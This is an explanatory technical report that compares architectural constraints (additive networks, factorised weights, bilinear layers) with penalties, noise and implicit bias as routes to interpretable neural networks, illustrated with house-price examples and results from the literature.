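# Can a network's architecture replace regularisation in making it interpretable?

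## What is being compared: structure, penalties and noise

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the outputs match a collection of examples. Training does not require the network to be easy to understand, so much interpretability research works backwards from a finished network, which is slow and often gives partial answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this work, notes that researchers who find one internal mechanism behind a behaviour cannot easily tell whether it is sufficient or only one of several.

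The alternative is to act before or during training, so that the finished network divides into parts a person can study one at a time. A designer can build the network so that it can compute only in separate parts, or leave its structure free and add something to training that discourages tangled solutions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) derives both approaches from one recipe, in which a requirement on the model becomes a constraint, and the constraint becomes either an architecture or a training objective. This raises the question of whether the right architecture could replace the training objective altogether.

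### One prediction, three networks

Suppose an unrestricted network predicts the price of a house from its size and age. It can compute almost any function F(size, age), so it may learn that age lowers the price of a small house but raises the price of a large one, because the large old houses in that town are attractive villas. No single curve can then describe the effect of age, because it depends on size, which statisticians call an interaction.

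A network can instead consist of two subnetworks, one that receives only the size and one that receives only the age, and add their outputs to a constant c: price = c + f(size) + g(age). No setting of the weights can produce an interaction between size and age, so plots of f and g together show the whole model.

The remaining option keeps the unrestricted network but charges it for interactions during training. This needs a way to measure them. Take four houses whose predicted prices, in thousands, are 200 (small, new), 400 (large, new), 150 (small, old) and 450 (large, old). Extra size adds 200 among the new houses and 300 among the old ones, and the difference of 100 is the interaction. In symbols, for sizes s and s′ and ages a and a′,

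Q = F(s, a) − F(s′, a) − F(s, a′) + F(s′, a′).

Q is zero for every choice of sizes and ages exactly when F is a function of size plus a function of age. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average of Q², so a larger λ penalises interactions more heavily.

In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) proposed this penalty in a form that handles any number of inputs and tested it on California Housing, a standard dataset of 20,433 districts with eight features each. The table gives each model's mean squared error on held-out districts, with prices in units of $100,000, and its remaining interaction as a share of the unrestricted network's.

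| Model | Test error | Interaction left |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 0.282 | 100% |
| One subnetwork per feature, outputs added | 0.388 | 0 |
| Decision trees with one split each, outputs added | 0.338 | 0 |
| Unrestricted network with penalty, λ = 1 | 0.328 | 1.6% |

The penalised network performs far better than the additive network, but the trees, which are also exactly additive, nearly match it. A good part of the additive network's deficit therefore comes from how it fits its curves, not from the ban on interactions. The ban does reduce accuracy here, because the value of a Californian house depends on latitude and longitude jointly. On three of the six datasets in Di Cecco's main comparison, the best additive model beat the unrestricted network. These results come from small networks trained on small tables of data and are reported in a single-author preprint, so they illustrate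 the choice but do little to settle it.

### Constraint, regularisation and implicit bias

The network built as f(size) + g(age) has an *architectural constraint*, a limit, fixed before training, on the functions or computations a network can express. It holds on every input. Such constraints are attractive because they offer guarantees. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on choosing architectures for mathematical data, describes exact structural guarantees that no amount of training data can supply. These guarantees hold only if the training software enforces the constraint. In one of Di Cecco's procedures, leftover momentum in the optimiser moved weights that should have stayed at zero, and the model's departure from additivity grew from about 0.000001 to 0.03 while its accuracy looked fine.

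*Regularisation* is a looser word. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) applies it to any supplementary technique meant to improve performance on new data, including architecture. Under that definition, it is nearly meaningless to ask whether architecture can replace regularisation. Older literature used the word only for penalty terms, which leaves out noise. A definition between the two is more useful for this comparison. Regularisation here means anything added to training that favours some solutions over others without forbidding any, which in practice means penalties and noise.

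The most common penalties do not target interactions specifically. *Weight decay*, also called L2 regularisation, penalises the squared size of the weights. The *L1 penalty* applies to their absolute values and drives many of them to zero. A designer who wants additivity can hope that small or sparse weights produce it, or can penalise interactions directly, as Di Cecco does.

Dropout regularises a network by adding noise. At each training step, it sets randomly chosen inputs or internal values to zero. If each input vanishes with probability p, an effect that needs k inputs at once survives with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, the separate effect of size survives half the time, and the joint effect of size and age only a quarter of the time. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proved a version of this and then trained networks on pure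 noise, where every pattern a network finds is spurious. Dropout shrank these spurious effects, especially those involving more inputs. Weight decay and early stopping did not preferentially shrink interactions. Dropout on the inputs also shrinks real interactions, and continues to do so even with more data.

A penalty, unlike a constraint, also requires the designer to choose its strength, λ. When Di Cecco tuned λ for accuracy alone, the search settled near 0.06 and the error on the housing data fell to 0.301. He describes the result as largely abandoning additivity. This seems slightly at odds with his sweep on a smaller network, where λ = 0.1 already removed 91 per cent of the measured interaction with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy probably depends on the last few per cent of the interaction, which a weak penalty does not remove.

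Many settings of the weights can fit the same houses equally well, and training favours some of them over others even without penalties or noise. The training algorithm's tendency to favour some solutions when no penalty applies is called its *implicit bias*. In simple cases, researchers can work out what this bias is. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) presents a method that recovers the known bias of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, in ordinary linear regression. For larger networks, a common explanation is that training favours simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this explanation also has to assume that the simple functions are the good ones.

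Architecture, penalties and implicit bias are all forms of inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues define this in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) as whatever lets a learner prioritise one solution over another independently of the data. Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that soft preferences should replace hard restrictions, since a flexible model that prefers simple solutions can do as well as a restricted one when the restriction is right, and better when it is only roughly right. He is concerned with accuracy on new data. Someone who wants to interpret a model has an extra reason to want a restriction to hold exactly, because a plot of f(size) shows the full effect of size only if no interaction between size and other inputs remains.

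### Four ways to force a computation into parts

*Factorised computation* is computation that the architecture forces into separate parts joined by a simple rule, such as a sum, a product or a choice of module. It comes in four main kinds.

- Additive: the output is a sum of functions that each see one input, or a few. The house-price model is the smallest useful case.
- Multiplicative: a layer multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, as in the bilinear layers that some researchers claim are easier to analyse than standard ones.
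- Partitioned latent variables: the network compresses its input into internal variables, called latents, and the design keeps these in separate slots that enter the computation separately. One slot might come to hold an object's colour and another its position.
- Modular: the network consists of subnetworks, and a fixed rule or a learned router decides which of them handle a given input.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, categorises methods differently from this report. It sorts designs for built-in interpretability into five families, one of which includes methods that make a standard network sparse through its training objective. Under the definitions above, these methods are regularisation.

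### Parts that exist and parts worth having

A network has *decomposable form* if its function can be rewritten exactly as a combination of separate parts, whatever those parts are. A *decomposable solution* is a trained network whose parts are few, recur across training runs and correspond to something meaningful in the task. The model f(size) + g(age) has decomposable form by construction, but training it may not produce a decomposable solution.

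In a hypothetical town, each house's size in square metres and age in years add up to 150. A 50-square-metre house is a century old and a 150-square-metre house is new. The price in thousands is twice the size. Three additive models price every house correctly: 2 × size, size + (150 − age), and 300 − 2 × age. Someone reading 2 × size would conclude that age does not matter, and someone reading 300 − 2 × age would conclude the same about size. The architecture allows all three models, and they fit the data equally well.

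The town example lacks *identifiability*, the property that the data and model assumptions determine the parts uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as order or scale. Moving the whole effect from size to age is not a harmless change, unlike adding 10 to f and subtracting 10 from g.

Real features rarely depend on each other so closely, but weaker dependence causes a milder form of the same problem. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) fitted several kinds of additive model to ten datasets, including COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants in a Florida county went on to reoffend. An additive model built from decision trees showed no effect of race on the predicted risk. A model built from smooth curves was only slightly less accurate and showed a strong effect. Both models had decomposable form, but a court official reading them would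 have drawn opposite conclusions about race.

On California Housing, Di Cecco compared the curves from four ways of fitting an additive model and found that they agreed wherever data were plentiful. He cautions that some features in this dataset are strongly correlated, so part of the agreement may come from the methods' shared bias towards smooth curves.

Even a unique set of parts may be unreadable. If the true price depends on an interaction, the best additive approximation may need jagged curves for f and g to make up for the missing interaction. An extreme example comes from Kolmogorov, who proved in 1957 that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can express every continuous function of several variables exactly. In general, those one-variable functions cannot all be smooth, and the standard constructions look like fractals. Di Cecco concludes that one-variable parts do not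 by themselves guarantee interpretability, and suggests that a smooth model with a small, measured interaction can be easier to understand than an exactly additive one.

Larger parts of a network can also mix unrelated features internally. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions, and varied how rarely each feature occurred to see when the networks would represent more features than they had dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must represent more than one feature. Separating a network into modules does not, on its own, prevent this sharing within a module.

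### What "substitute" could mean

The claim that structure can substitute for regularisation has at least three readings, and an experiment that supports one may count against another.

The strongest form of the claim is that a network with the right architecture, trained with no penalty and no noise, would reach a solution as decomposable as a regularised network's. *Structure by Architecture*, a paper on image models, makes this claim.

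A weaker reading is that structure lets a network reach the same solution with a smaller penalty or less noise, though it still needs some regularisation. A comparison at a single penalty strength cannot establish this, because the claim is about how much regularisation is needed.

Structure and regularisation may instead do different jobs, in which case a designer needs both. The town where size and age add up to 150 fits this reading. The architecture removes the interaction, but something else must determine how to divide the price between f and g. Researchers have built a penalty for this that discourages correlation between the fitted parts, and Di Cecco says that combining it with his own is the most promising experiment he did not run.

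Regularisation may also be enough without a structured architecture. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that noise, or an equivalent penalty, leads networks to modular solutions on modular problems, even though such solutions are a tiny fraction of those that work.

To tell these readings apart, an experimenter has to train four networks: one with both the structure and the regularisation, one with only the structure, one with only the regularisation, and one with neither. Omitting the last is a tempting mistake. If that network also finds the right parts, the cause is implicit bias, and a structured network's success without regularisation is little evidence that the structure helped.

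### Why the right answer has to be known in advance

All of this assumes that researchers can recognise a decomposable solution. On most tasks nobody knows the correct parts, so researchers judge by whether the parts they find look sensible. Gao and colleagues warn that the usual measures, such as sparsity and modularity, do not reliably indicate what people can understand. They also warn that an explanation built into a model may look plausible but misrepresent the model's reasoning.

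Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed that plausible descriptions of a model's features can be misleading. They used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. A second language model described each feature in words, and a score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The researchers ran this procedure on trained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models, even though the random copies had learned nothing. The standard score did not capture a difference in the features themselves, which mostly stayed tied to single words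 or word fragments in the random copies but grew more abstract in later layers of the trained models.

A *known-answer task* avoids the problem because its correct decomposition is known beforehand, so a researcher can check a trained network's parts against it. For house prices, the researcher would invent a rule, say 2 × size − age, generate prices from it, train the network and compare f with 2 × size. Real data occasionally contain part of a known answer. In a set of intensive-care records that Chang and colleagues studied, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors seldom order that test for healthier patients, so predicted mortality ought to drop sharply at exactly 332. Tree-based additive models showed the drop. The smooth-curve model could not represent it and instead bent its curve over the whole range from 300 to 600, understating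 the risk for patients in that range.

Knowing which function a network computes is not enough to identify how it computes it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. Many subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, a single subnetwork could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the strictest causal test. For example, "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" both describe XOR, but they use different sets of logic gates. A good known-answer task therefore has to specify the correct internal parts as well as the correct outputs.

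## How structure and penalties are related mathematically

The ban on interactions in the house-price example is the limiting case of the penalty on them. As the penalty's strength λ grows, the best penalised model approaches the best model that obeys the ban. Structure can also change the effect of a penalty. Splitting each weight into a product of several factors doesn't change which functions a network can compute, but it does change which of them weight decay favours.

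### A constraint as the limit of a penalty

Let L be a model's error on the training data, which is never negative, and let P be a penalty that is zero when the model satisfies a constraint and positive otherwise. Training minimises L + λP, where λ > 0 is the weight on the penalty. The best model that satisfies the constraint has some error L* and its penalty is zero, so the minimum of L + λP is at most L*. The penalised model's error is then at most L*, and its penalty P is at most L*/λ, which goes to zero as λ goes to infinity. If the models converge as λ grows, their limit satisfies the constraint and fits the data as well as the constraint allows.

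The prices of the four kinds of house described earlier have an interaction Q of 100. If the data contain n houses of each kind, a flexible model that minimises the sum of squared errors plus λQ², with Q now calculated from its predictions, has an interaction of 100n/(n + 4λ). For n = 1, that is 20 at λ = 1, 2.4 at λ = 10 and 0.25 at λ = 100. As λ grows, the predictions approach 175 for every small house and 425 for every large one. In that limit age has no effect on the predictions, although it lowers the actual price of small houses by 50 and raises that of large ones by 50.

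In the limit, no amount of data can outweigh the penalty. At λ = 10, 1,000 houses of each kind are enough for the penalised model to keep an interaction of 96. An additive network would still have no interaction after a million sales, so it cannot be used to find out whether the town has one.

Some penalties do reduce the interaction to exactly zero at a finite strength. With λ|Q| in place of λQ², this happens once λ reaches 50n. But that threshold rises with n, so if λ stays fixed, enough new data would bring the interaction back.

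The results so far describe the minimum of L + λP, which training still has to find. In the house example, the training objective curves 1 + 4λ/n times more sharply along the interaction than in other directions. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the sharpest direction, so a large λ slows progress in the other directions. A related problem, which *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (2017) describes as well known in optimisation, is that with many penalty terms the optimiser is likely to minimise those and not the rest of the objective. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a penalty of fixed strength also doesn't guarantee that the violation falls below a chosen threshold.

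Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise a different kind of penalty, one on the constrained quantity itself rather than on the amount by which it exceeds its bound. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x never gives this answer, because the minimum is always at one end of the range. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the bound, and when c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is smaller than it needs to be. The limit argument above does not apply to this kind of penalty, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations, such as λQ², from their criticism.

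Ramirez and colleagues' criticism of penalties applies to weight decay and the L1 penalty when a designer uses them to hit a target. In one example, it took seven full training runs to find a penalty strength that made half of a network's weights zero, to within one percentage point. Ramirez and colleagues instead adjust the strength during training, raising it while the model exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. This cannot happen with the constraint that an additive network's architecture imposes.

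### How factorising a weight changes weight decay

Suppose a network replaces a weight w with a product uv and trains u and v separately. It can compute the same functions as before, so this factorisation is not an architectural constraint. But weight decay now charges for u² + v² instead of w², and

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|uv|.

When a weight w is written as a product uv, the smallest possible value of the penalty u² + v² is 2|w|, which occurs when u and v both have size √|w|. Weight decay on the factors thus acts as an L1 penalty on w. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (Hoff, 2016) proves this for whole vectors of weights and any error function, and uses it to fit sparse models by repeatedly solving regressions with squared penalties.

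*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives the two-factor result from the fact that an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean. The same fact covers three factors. If w = uvz, then

u² + v² + z² ≥ 3(u²v²z²)^(1/3) = 3|w|^(2/3),

with equality when all three factors have the same size. With D factors, the least cost is D|w|^(2/D).

The exponent determines how a network should divide an effect among its parts. Suppose a network must produce a total effect of 1 from eight interchangeable parts, such as eight copies of the same input. It can use one part at size 1 or all eight at size 1/8.

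| Factors per weight | Cost of one weight | One part of size 1 | Eight parts of size 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size² | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 × size | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 × size^(2/3) | 3 | 6 |

So weight decay favours spreading the effect when the weights are unfactorised, favours neither spreading nor concentration when they have two factors, and favours concentration when they have three. A designer who adds weight decay to encourage a model with few parts may instead get one with many, depending on how the weights are factorised.

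With two factors per weight, different ways of splitting an effect between inputs have equal penalties only when the inputs are interchangeable. Suppose one input has strength 1 and another has strength 0.9. For a total effect of 1, plain weight decay gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.50. With two factors, the penalty is smallest when the stronger input has a weight of 1 and the weaker one has a weight of 0.

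In the hypothetical town where size and age add up to 150, the price could be 2 × size, size + (150 − age) or 300 − 2 × age. If training penalises the two slopes but not the constant, the penalties under unfactorised weight decay are 4, 2 and 4, so training picks the model that divides the effect equally between size and age. If each slope is a product of two factors, the penalty is 4 for all three models and doesn't favour any of them. With three factors, the penalties are 4.8, 6 and 4.8, which rules out the equal split but leaves size alone and age alone tied. The three-factor architecture gives a model with fewer parts, but one training run could still attribute prices to size and another to age.

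*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to every network. If each weight is a product of D factors, weight decay on the factors gives the same local and global minima as a penalty of |w|^(2/D) on the original weights. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) also covers penalties on groups of weights, which can set all the weights in a group to zero at once.

With three or more factors, the penalty also makes it hard for a weight to move away from zero. If three factors each have a small size ε, their product changes the error by an amount proportional to ε³, while the penalty rises in proportion to ε². For small enough ε, the penalty rises by more than the error can fall, so a weight whose factors are all zero is at a local minimum for any data. With two factors, both changes are proportional to ε², so the weight can move away from zero if doing so reduces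 the error enough.

In Hoff's simulations, three algorithms for the L1 problem reached the same objective value to within 0.001 per cent on 100 simulated datasets. With a four-factor penalty on the same datasets, the values differed by up to 0.4 per cent, and when Hoff simulated yes-or-no outcomes instead, they differed by up to 4.3 per cent. Within each experiment, the algorithms' estimates were about equally accurate, so one could not have told from accuracy alone that they had reached different solutions.

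In networks, a theorem about minima does not guarantee that training will reach the sparse ones. Kolb and colleagues found that standard starting weights consistently failed with more than two factors, because a product of several small random numbers is usually close to zero. The result also depended on the step size. In one small image classifier with four factors, small and large steps gave the same accuracy, but large steps left only 0.6 per cent of the weights in use while small steps produced no sparsity.

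Weight decay also has to apply to every factor. If it applies to u but not to v, training can shrink u and enlarge v without changing w, and the penalty falls towards zero.

### From single weights to matrices and bilinear layers

A weight matrix W is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. The strength of each piece is called a singular value, and the number of pieces with non-zero strength is the rank of W. If the architecture represents W as a product ABᵀ, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped, the two-factor argument applies to each piece. For a given W, the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, is the sum of the singular values of W, called the nuclear norm. Penalising the nuclear norm is the matrix version of an L1 penalty, because it drives whole pieces to zero.

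In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) analysed a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs. In this network, weight decay of strength λ lowers each singular value by λ and removes any that are λ or smaller. If the singular values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a strength of 0.4 leaves three, at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In a network with a single matrix W, the same strength would divide every singular value by 1.4 and remove none. For general losses, they proved that the weight-decay penalty approaches the nuclear-norm penalty exponentially fast during training, in the idealised case of infinitely small steps and bounded weights.

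This already affects ordinary language models. The attention layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for these models, multiply pairs of weight matrices directly. Kobayashi and colleagues found that training language and vision models with weight decay substantially reduced the rank of these products, an unintended result of combining a common penalty with a factorised structure. This sometimes damaged language-model performance, and setting weight decay separately for attention layers helped.

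Low rank gives a reader fewer pieces to study, but it does not make the hidden units between A and B meaningful. Replacing A with AR and B with BR, for any rotation R, rotates those units without changing the product ABᵀ or the weight-decay penalty. Two training runs can therefore produce the same W but divide it differently among their hidden units.

A bilinear layer has three factors. Each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the inputs, a·x and b·x, multiplies them, and sends the result to the outputs along a vector p. Its contribution is p(a·x)(b·x), and its strength is σ = ‖p‖‖a‖‖b‖. Weight decay on all three vectors gives a penalty of at least 3σ^(2/3), so the third row of the table applies: for an effect of strength 1, the minimum penalty is 3 if one hidden unit produces it and 6 if eight identical units share it. Rotating the hidden units also generally changes the function, because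 multiplying mixtures of units creates new cross terms. This suggests that bilinear layers with weight decay should have fewer and better-defined parts than products of two matrices. The section on bilinear layers compares this prediction with measurements.

The algebra comes from a different field. In *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*, Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018) studied models that predict missing facts, such as (Washington, capital of, USA), by summing products of three factors. They showed that squared penalties on the factors act as a 2/3-power penalty on the strengths of the products, and that this penalty is not convex, so separate local minima are possible. Replacing the squares with cubes turns it into an ordinary sum of strengths, so a designer can undo the effect of a third factor by changing the exponent.

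The cubic penalty improved predictions only slightly. Adding a reversed copy of every fact helped much more, raising the basic model's ranking score on one benchmark from 0.40 to 0.86. Lacroix and colleagues measured accuracy but did not examine whether the learned products meant anything, so the choice of penalty may still matter for interpretation.

An ordinary network that computes a curve from one input has a similar hidden structure, because each hidden unit combines an incoming and an outgoing weight. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that a very wide network of this kind, with very light weight decay, tends to learn curves with a small total amount of bending, ∫|f″(x)|dx. In an additive model built from such subnetworks, weight decay would therefore tend to simplify the curves, but it would not determine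 how an effect is divided between correlated inputs.

### What happens without a penalty

If λ is zero, factorising the weights does not change which models fit best. Any effect must then come from the path training takes, which is the implicit bias described earlier.

Suppose the negative gradient of the loss with respect to a weight w is g, where g is positive. Under gradient descent with very small steps, an unfactorised weight grows at rate g. If w = uv and both factors have the same size, w grows at rate 2g|w|, because each factor's growth is proportional to the size of the other. With D factors of equal size, the rate is Dg|w|^(2 − 2/D). A factorised weight therefore grows very slowly while it is small and faster as it gets larger, so a weight that gets slightly ahead can fit the data before the others have grown.

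A simplified calculation shows how strongly this depends on the starting size. Two parts start at the same size. The data push the first with a constant force of 1 and the second with a constant force of 0.9 until the first part reaches size 1. The table gives the size of the second part at that moment.

| Factors per weight | Both start at 0.01 | Both start at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
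| 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.0008 |

With a small enough start, the factorised models use almost nothing but the first part, even though no penalty discourages the second.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found the same tendency in matrices. They tried to recover a 50-by-50 symmetric matrix of rank two from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. Gradient descent on the factors, starting near zero, still came close to the true matrix, even when the factors were large enough to express any rank. They conjectured that, with small enough steps and starting weights, gradient descent always finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in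 any order gives the same result. A special case of the proof covers single weights, where gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm.

Later experiments cast doubt on the general conjecture. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) filled in missing entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank five and ten. When many entries were known, gradient descent approached the smallest nuclear norm. When few were known, it found solutions with lower effective rank and higher nuclear norm, and products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries better than products of two. Arora and colleagues also proved that singular values follow the growth law above, with the number of matrices in place of D, and argued that there may be no single norm that describes the outcome. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) reports a similar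 gap in another model, where gradient descent from small weights needed fewer examples to recover the truth than nuclear norm minimisation did.

Alternatively, training can be described as building the matrix greedily, adding one piece at a time and stopping when the matrix fits the data. According to the literature review in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024), earlier work proved this under certain assumptions. This description fits the growth law better than a fixed norm does, because each singular value stays near zero until training adds its piece.

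Large starting weights weaken the effect. Woodworth and colleagues exactly solved a simple linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. Very small starting weights lead to the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm, very large ones to the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm, and intermediate ones to something in between. If only r of d inputs matter, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, whereas the L2 solution needs on the order of d. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) also notes that large starting weights can put training into a "lazy" regime, in which the network behaves much like a linear model with fixed features.

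The starting weights may need to be impractically small. In the two-factor model, they can need to be exponentially small to get close to the L1 solution, while with three or more factors they need only be polynomially small. Starting near zero also slows training, because gradient descent stalls at zero. Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments with deeper non-linear networks that standard starting weights lie near the edge of the lazy regime. Widening a factorised matrix model can push it into that regime even when its initial outputs are small. A designer therefore cannot assume that a factorised network will favour sparse solutions at its usual settings.

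Even in the ideal limit, implicit bias does not simply reproduce weight decay. With three factors, weight decay gives a 2/3-power penalty, but Woodworth and colleagues proved that their model without a penalty still approaches the L1 solution, however many factors it has. If the eight interchangeable parts start equal, the data change them equally, and they stay at 1/8 each throughout training. Weight decay on three factors would give that arrangement twice the penalty of using one part, and any small imbalance would then tend to grow. If the parts start slightly unequal, the largest also grows relative to the others in three-factor training without a penalty, but the random starting weights determine which part that is.

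### Input noise as a penalty on derivatives

Noise can also act as a penalty. Suppose that at every training step a small random number ε, with mean zero and variance σ², is added to the input x of a function f. For small ε,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + εf′(x) + ½ε²f″(x).

Substituting this into the squared error (f(x + ε) − y)² and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms of order σ⁴,

(f(x) − y)² + σ²[f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)f″(x)].

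*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits this kind of derivation to Bishop (1995). *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) explains that when the model fits the training data, f(x) − y is close to zero and the last term vanishes. This leaves a penalty of σ² times the squared slope, so training favours functions that are flat around the training examples. With several inputs and independent noise on each, the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared slopes.

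For a linear model, each slope is a weight, and input noise is equivalent to plain weight decay. Factorising the weights doesn't change the noise penalty. A slope of w adds σ²w² whether it comes from one weight or three factors, because the noise acts on the function and not on the way the network stores it. With the eight copies of an input, the penalty is σ² if the effect is concentrated in one copy and σ²/8 if it is spread evenly over all eight, since independent noise partly averages out. Input noise therefore favours spreading even in the three-factor architecture, where weight decay favours concentration, so using both there applies opposing pressures.

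If noise enters inside the network, between the factors, so that the output is v(ux + ε), it adds σ²v² to the expected loss. Training can reduce this term towards zero by shrinking v and enlarging u. Adding weight decay of strength λ to u prevents this, and the smallest combined penalty for a given w = uv is then 2σ√λ|w|, which is again an L1 penalty.

Small input noise is also a poor way to remove interactions specifically. For the function f = x₁x₂, noise adds an average penalty of σ²(x₁² + x₂²) + σ⁴. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the slopes contribute 0.02 and the interaction itself contributes 0.0001. An additive function with the same slopes would incur the same 0.02 penalty. Dropout, which removes inputs entirely instead of changing them slightly, has a much stronger effect on interactions, as the section on additive models describes.

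To discourage interactions with small noise, a designer has to penalise second derivatives. *Adding noise to the input of a model* shows that adding noise to a suitably chosen objective that already contains a penalty contributes a term for the function's squared second derivatives. These include the mixed derivative with respect to size and age, which is zero everywhere exactly when a smooth model is additive in the two. But they also include the curvature of f(size) and g(age), so the penalty would flatten an additive model's curves as well as reduce interactions.

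## Additive models: limiting which inputs may interact

An additive model has no interactions however sharply its curves bend, so it avoids the flattening that a penalty on second derivatives causes. Statisticians have used the form since the 1980s under the name generalised additive model. It predicts an outcome y from inputs x₁ to x_p through

g(average of y) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

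where β is a constant and each f is a curve fitted to the data. The function g sets the scale on which the effects add up. For house prices it can leave the average unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, g is usually the log-odds, because a sum of curves can take any value and a probability cannot.

### One small network per input

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) used an additive model like the house-price one, with a separate neural network for each curve. A person can read the model by running each network over the range of its input and plotting the output. The height of the curve is exactly that input's contribution, so someone with the plots could work out any prediction by hand. These models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as earlier additive models.

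Each network's training has to take the other networks' predictions into account. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the price is twice their common value. If a separate network is trained on each input, both learn to double it, and their sum is twice the right price. On California Housing, Di Cecco trained one network per input separately and then combined their outputs with fitted weights. The test error was 0.499, close to that of linear regression. When he instead retrained each network in turn on what the others left unexplained, the error fell to 0.380.

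Additive models can differ widely in accuracy, depending on how they fit each input's curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020) notes that one-input networks can overfit small datasets, but smaller networks may be unable to follow the true curve. In Di Cecco's test on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, the neural additive model had an error of 80, the unrestricted network 64, and a sum of one-split trees, which is also additive, 32. He attributes the trees' lower error to sharp thresholds in inputs such as curing age. Comparing only the two networks would have led to the wrong conclusion that predicting concrete strength well requires interactions between inputs.

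The same sum appears in some image decoders and in the concept layer of the language model Steerling-8B, both of which later sections cover.

### Pairwise terms and the functional ANOVA

Designers often relax the ban on interactions by adding terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for chosen pairs of inputs, which a person can view as heat maps. Tsang, Liu and colleagues compared such pairwise models with additive models and unrestricted networks on two datasets in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018). On California Housing, the additive model's typical error was 0.51 standard deviations of the price, the pairwise model's was 0.44 and the unrestricted network's was 0.45. On bicycle rentals, the corresponding errors were 0.55, 0.31 and 0.22. Adding pairs therefore removed all of the additive model's extra error relative to the unrestricted network on housing, and most of it on bicycle rentals.

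Pairwise terms also introduce a new ambiguity, because a term for two inputs can include the effect of either input alone. The four houses from earlier cost 200 (small, new), 400 (large, new), 150 (small, old) and 450 (large, old). The table gives two additive descriptions that both match these prices exactly.

| Part | Measured from the average house | Measured from a small, new house |
|---|---|---|
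| Constant | 300 | 200 |
| Size | −125 if small, +125 if large | +200 if large |
| Age | none | −50 if old |
| Size and age together | +25 if small and new or large and old, otherwise −25 | +100 if large and old |

A reader would conclude from the first column that age has no effect of its own, and from the second that it lowers the price by 50.

Functional analysis of variance, or *functional ANOVA*, resolves this by requiring that an interaction contain only what no function of fewer inputs can explain. For a pair, this means f_ij must average to zero over x_i at every fixed value of x_j, and vice versa. Each main effect must also average to zero. If the four kinds of house are equally common, the first column meets these requirements and the second does not.

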